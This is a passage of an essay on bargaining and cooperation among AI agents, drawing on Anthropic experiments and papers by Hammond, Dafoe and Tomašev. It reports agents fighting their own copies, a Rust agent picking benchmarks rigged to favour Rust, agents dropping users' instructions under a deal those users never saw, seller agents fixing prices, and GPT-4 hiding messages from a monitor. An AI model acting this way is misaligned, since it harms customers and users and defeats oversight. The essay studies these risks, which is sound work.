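The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, from June 2026, invited proposals on realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, and the oversight of deployed agents. The announcement doesn't mention bargaining. The emphasis has moved from the skills a single agent needs towards the systems in which many agents interact, and from encouraging cooperation towards asking which kinds are desirable. This is a change of degree, since Dafoe and colleagues had already discussed collusion and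 coercion.

### Getting agents to negotiate

In most bargaining experiments, the researchers tell the agents that they are negotiating. A deployed agent may instead run into a conflict while doing something else. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which three copies of a Claude model worked on the same software for up to four hours. Each had instructions to convert it to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

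Anthropic ran a conflict between three agents 120 times per model and recorded how each run ended. Some runs ended in a truce, where all three agents agreed on a resolution. Others ended by force, ended when all but one agent gave up, or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

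The 98% figure overstates how restrained Mythos 5 was, because in some runs with it and with the related Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that restraint and general capability are separate, and that more capable models can also take forceful action faster. The results more clearly support the weaker claim that capability doesn't guarantee restraint, although the newer model ended in agreement far more often.

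The three agents could not compromise, because the software could end up in only one language, but they could still gain by avoiding a fight. Suppose success is worth 12 to each principal, each agent has a one-in-three chance of winning, and fighting reduces each principal's payoff by 3. Each principal's expected payoff is then 12/3 − 3 = 1 from fighting and 12/3 = 4 from drawing lots.

Some Mythos 5 agents reached a similar solution by holding a tournament to see which programming language performed best, and the losers conceded. But the agent assigned to Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. The dispute had moved from the language to the test, and the agent that noticed this had an advantage. The losers also abandoned their users' instructions because of an agreement those users had never seen.

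Anthropic would like agents to work unsupervised but to stop and ask a person when instructions conflict. Asking works well when one company owns the software and gave contradictory orders by mistake. When the instructions come from rivals, asking only returns the conflict to them, and they may still need agents to negotiate on their behalf.

Agents also need somewhere to negotiate. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' instructions and the underlying model's tendency to collaborate.

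Another proposal, from Hammond and colleagues, is to adjust training data to make models less vengeful and less inclined to see every interaction as pure conflict. In simulated games, agents have cooperated better when they disliked inequality or cared more about future rewards. However, Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will help when self-interested companies develop the agents independently. A company whose agent readily gives way will lose to one whose agent doesn't, just as flexible agents gave way to rigid ones in the concert game.

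Agents that share a model might have a further reason for restraint. Each could reason that the others will probably do whatever it does, so if it starts a fight, they will probably fight too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. The older Claude models fought their own copies anyway. Agents from different developers would have less reason to expect each other to behave alike.

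### Agreements that harm outsiders

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents compete as sellers. All could buy the same goods at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Theory predicts that sellers acting independently in such a market will undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents could exchange private messages, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3.

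An agreement is Pareto-efficient only relative to a particular group. Suppose customers buy 30 − *p* units at price *p*, and each unit costs the sellers 10.

| Price | Units sold | Sellers' combined profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

(The customers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid.)

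A price of 20 maximizes the sellers' combined profit, so agreeing on it is efficient for them as a group. Three identical sellers who share the sales get 33.3 each, which is also the outcome under Nash's rule if failure to agree means competing at cost. But the customers lose 150, more than the 100 the sellers gain. Because the customers are not party to the negotiation, their losses don't count under any of the axioms.

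Removing private messages did not solve the problem. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because competition also pushes identical sellers towards the same price. The important measure is how far the price stays above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Theory explains how sellers can keep prices high without talking. A seller that slightly undercuts the price of 20 takes nearly the whole profit of 100 for one round. If the others respond by charging 10 from then on, it earns nothing afterwards. With three sellers, keeping the high price is better for each if a payoff one round later is worth at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff now. With eight, it must be worth at least seven-eighths as much. Sellers can enforce this harmful arrangement only because everyone can see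 the prices. Visible moves also helped agents in Diplomacy enforce useful contracts.

Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a finding by Assad and colleagues that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in markets with any competition, and they consider this strong evidence of collusion. The software was far simpler than a language model, so collusion evidently does not require sophisticated bargaining.

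Regulators could monitor agents' messages, but agents may be able to hide information in them. In a test by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 passed secret messages inside innocent-looking text, undetected by an equally capable monitor, 26% of the time. Other researchers have found that coarser price steps, or changes to how pricing programs learn, can hinder collusion. Hammond and colleagues point out that this work covers a narrow range of economic settings. The law is also uncertain because it is hard to determine a pricing program's intent.

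A ban on cooperation between competitors would go too far. The depot firms compete for customers, yet everyone may benefit if their trucks don't block the gate. The harm depends on the particular agreement. Suppose S4 sends trucks past houses at night, which harms residents by 80, while S2 does them no harm. If all values are measured in a common unit, including this harm lowers the total value of S4 from 223 to 143, below the 170 of S2. The firms would still choose S4 under Nash's rule. Residents could have their own agent at the talks, but negotiations with many parties are harder to conclude, and someone would have to decide who counts as affected. A rule against night deliveries would be simpler in this case, although legislators cannot foresee every harmful agreement.

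### Skills that serve cooperation and coercion

The skills that help an agent reach agreements can also help it take advantage of others. An agent that understands what its counterpart needs can find a better deal for both or make a more effective threat. Learning to make honest statements believable also teaches an agent something about making lies believable. The ability to make commitments supports both promises and threats.

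Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless propose that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to be beneficial. Cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, and Dafoe and colleagues expect harm to outsiders, which is a side effect, to be smaller in total when the skills are widespread. They also argue that improvements in cooperative skill add up, whereas improvements in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder and remain evenly matched. Finally, they argue from history that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones.

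The depot example shows both the appeal of the second argument and a weakness in it. A's threat to block the gate, which would leave A worse off by 10 and B by 200, moved Nash's solution from S4 to S5. If B can make an equivalent threat, disagreement gives each firm −210 and Nash's rule selects S4 again. But if talks fail, each firm now loses 210 on top of the deal it missed. If talks fail 5% of the time, this extra loss averages 10.5 per firm.

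Dafoe and colleagues recognise that their argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and note that leaders with nuclear weapons have been careful with each other. But that is one historical case, and deterrence has to keep working. The agents' skills must also be roughly equal to cancel out, which is doubtful when some principals can afford much better agents than others.

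Researchers could focus on capabilities that mainly help cooperation, rather than improve everything together. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversation may be one, because an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. They also suggest trusted mediators, hardware that can verify what an agent observed, and commitments that bind only when all parties consent, such as contracts.

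The argument about conversation assumes that agents know which messages to ignore. Results on TERMS-Bench suggest that language models often don't. In Anthropic's test of this ability, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Agents must also accept surprising information when it is true, so making them more suspicious would not be enough. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. An agent at the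 depot has the same difficulty when B claims that S5 would ruin it, because the claim could be a bluff or the most important fact in the negotiation.

Contracts protect the people who sign them, but they can also harm outsiders, as when companies agree to fix prices. They work partly because breaking them brings punishment, so an agent that can enforce contracts has some ability to coerce. Training may further mix cooperative skills with competitive ones, since competition between groups seems to be an effective way to teach cooperation within them.

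Researchers have not settled whether AI agents' cooperative skills can be separated from their coercive ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites theoretical and experimental work on this question. The foundation has also funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities, some of which are also essential for cooperation. Without such measures, a developer cannot easily tell whether a new training method has improved one kind of skill more than the other.

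### Testing cooperative competence

Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A bargaining test needs cases in which the agent should walk away, which some recent tests include, and cases in which a deal would benefit both agents at a third party's expense. Few bargaining tests record what happens to anyone outside the negotiation.

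In tests of bargaining agents, the choice of counterparts matters as much as the choice of cases. An agent should face some counterparts that are stubborn, some that lie, some that are weaker than it is, and some that follow a different idea of fairness. Neither the agent's own payoff nor the combined payoff is enough by itself, so a useful report would give both sides' payoffs for each type of counterpart, and how often the agent kept agreements it could have gained by breaking.

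The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gives especially high priority to both capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions measured a propensity, since nobody asked the agents to negotiate. The older models might have reached a truce if told to try. A developer would need results both with and without such an instruction, because better instructions could fix a lack of inclination but not a lack of ability.

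Agents that merely avoid conflict can appear to cooperate. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made changes that clashed, and they abandoned much of this work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents combined most of their changes successfully, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still combined most of their changes. All three newer models would have scored well on a test that only counted clashes. Similarly, a bargaining agent could have few disputes only because it avoids any deal that might cause one, so a low count wouldn't show that it cooperates well.

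Laboratory tests alone cannot show that their results apply outside the laboratory. Hammond and colleagues call for studies that compare simulations with real deployments. Such studies would require companies to share records of how their agents' negotiations ended, including those that failed.

### Reputation, enforcement and market design

People trade with strangers partly because those who cheat can lose their reputation or be taken to court. Anthropic notes that AI agents currently have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes how to build equivalents for them.

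One proposal bases reputation on verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates that are hard to alter without detection. After a sale, a marketplace could sign a certificate that the seller delivered as promised. The seller's agent would keep it and show it to later buyers, whose agents would check the signature. A buyer would still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace that signed it. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

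Suppose A signs S3 and then uses the depot at the hours of S6, which raises its payoff by 60. If B has a one in four chance of proving it, a bad record must reduce A's future payoffs by at least 240 to make cheating unprofitable. That is less than A would gain from two future deals on the terms of S3, so reputation could deter cheating between regular traders. But if A's agent can return under a new name, A loses only what it takes to build a new record. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose lasting digital identities and, for some purposes, proof that a distinct human being is behind an account. Such proof may require an iris scan or a network of personal contacts, which is a lot to require for a small sale such as a bicycle.

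Credentials can also reveal too much, such as an agent's spending limit. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could let an agent prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget. But they cannot prove how much the purchase is worth to the agent's principal, so they do not solve the main problem of private information.

Agents may deal too quickly for people to supervise each transaction. Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated overseers watch the market and flag suspicious activity. Other automated systems could then freeze a transaction while they collect evidence, and human experts would decide the difficult cases. This system would require records that nobody can alter. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI overseers might collude with the agents they oversee. The records might also help a cartel if every seller could read them, since each could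 check that the others had kept their prices up. Giving the full records only to regulators would reduce that danger, but then a wronged party would depend on the regulator to act.

It is also unclear who should pay when bargaining between agents causes harm. The harm may come from a faulty model, a careless instruction, an attack by another agent, or an interaction that nobody planned. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. This could work for sellers' agents that agree on a price by exchanging messages. It would be harder to apply to agents that only watch one another's prices, because a court would first have to decide that they formed a group.

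Market designers can also replace some bargaining with bidding. In a scheme based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work, every user receives the same amount of a special currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. The aim is that no user prefers another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets prevent rich users from outbidding everyone else, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that better agents may still bid more cleverly. People without agents would have no say, and a fair allocation may produce less total value than an unequal one.

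These institutions are mostly proposals. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials on limited tasks, such as managing a university's energy use or a city's delivery vehicles, before anyone relies on them more widely. Part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 grant money is for stress-testing the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, and the foundation expected to announce the recipients in the autumn.
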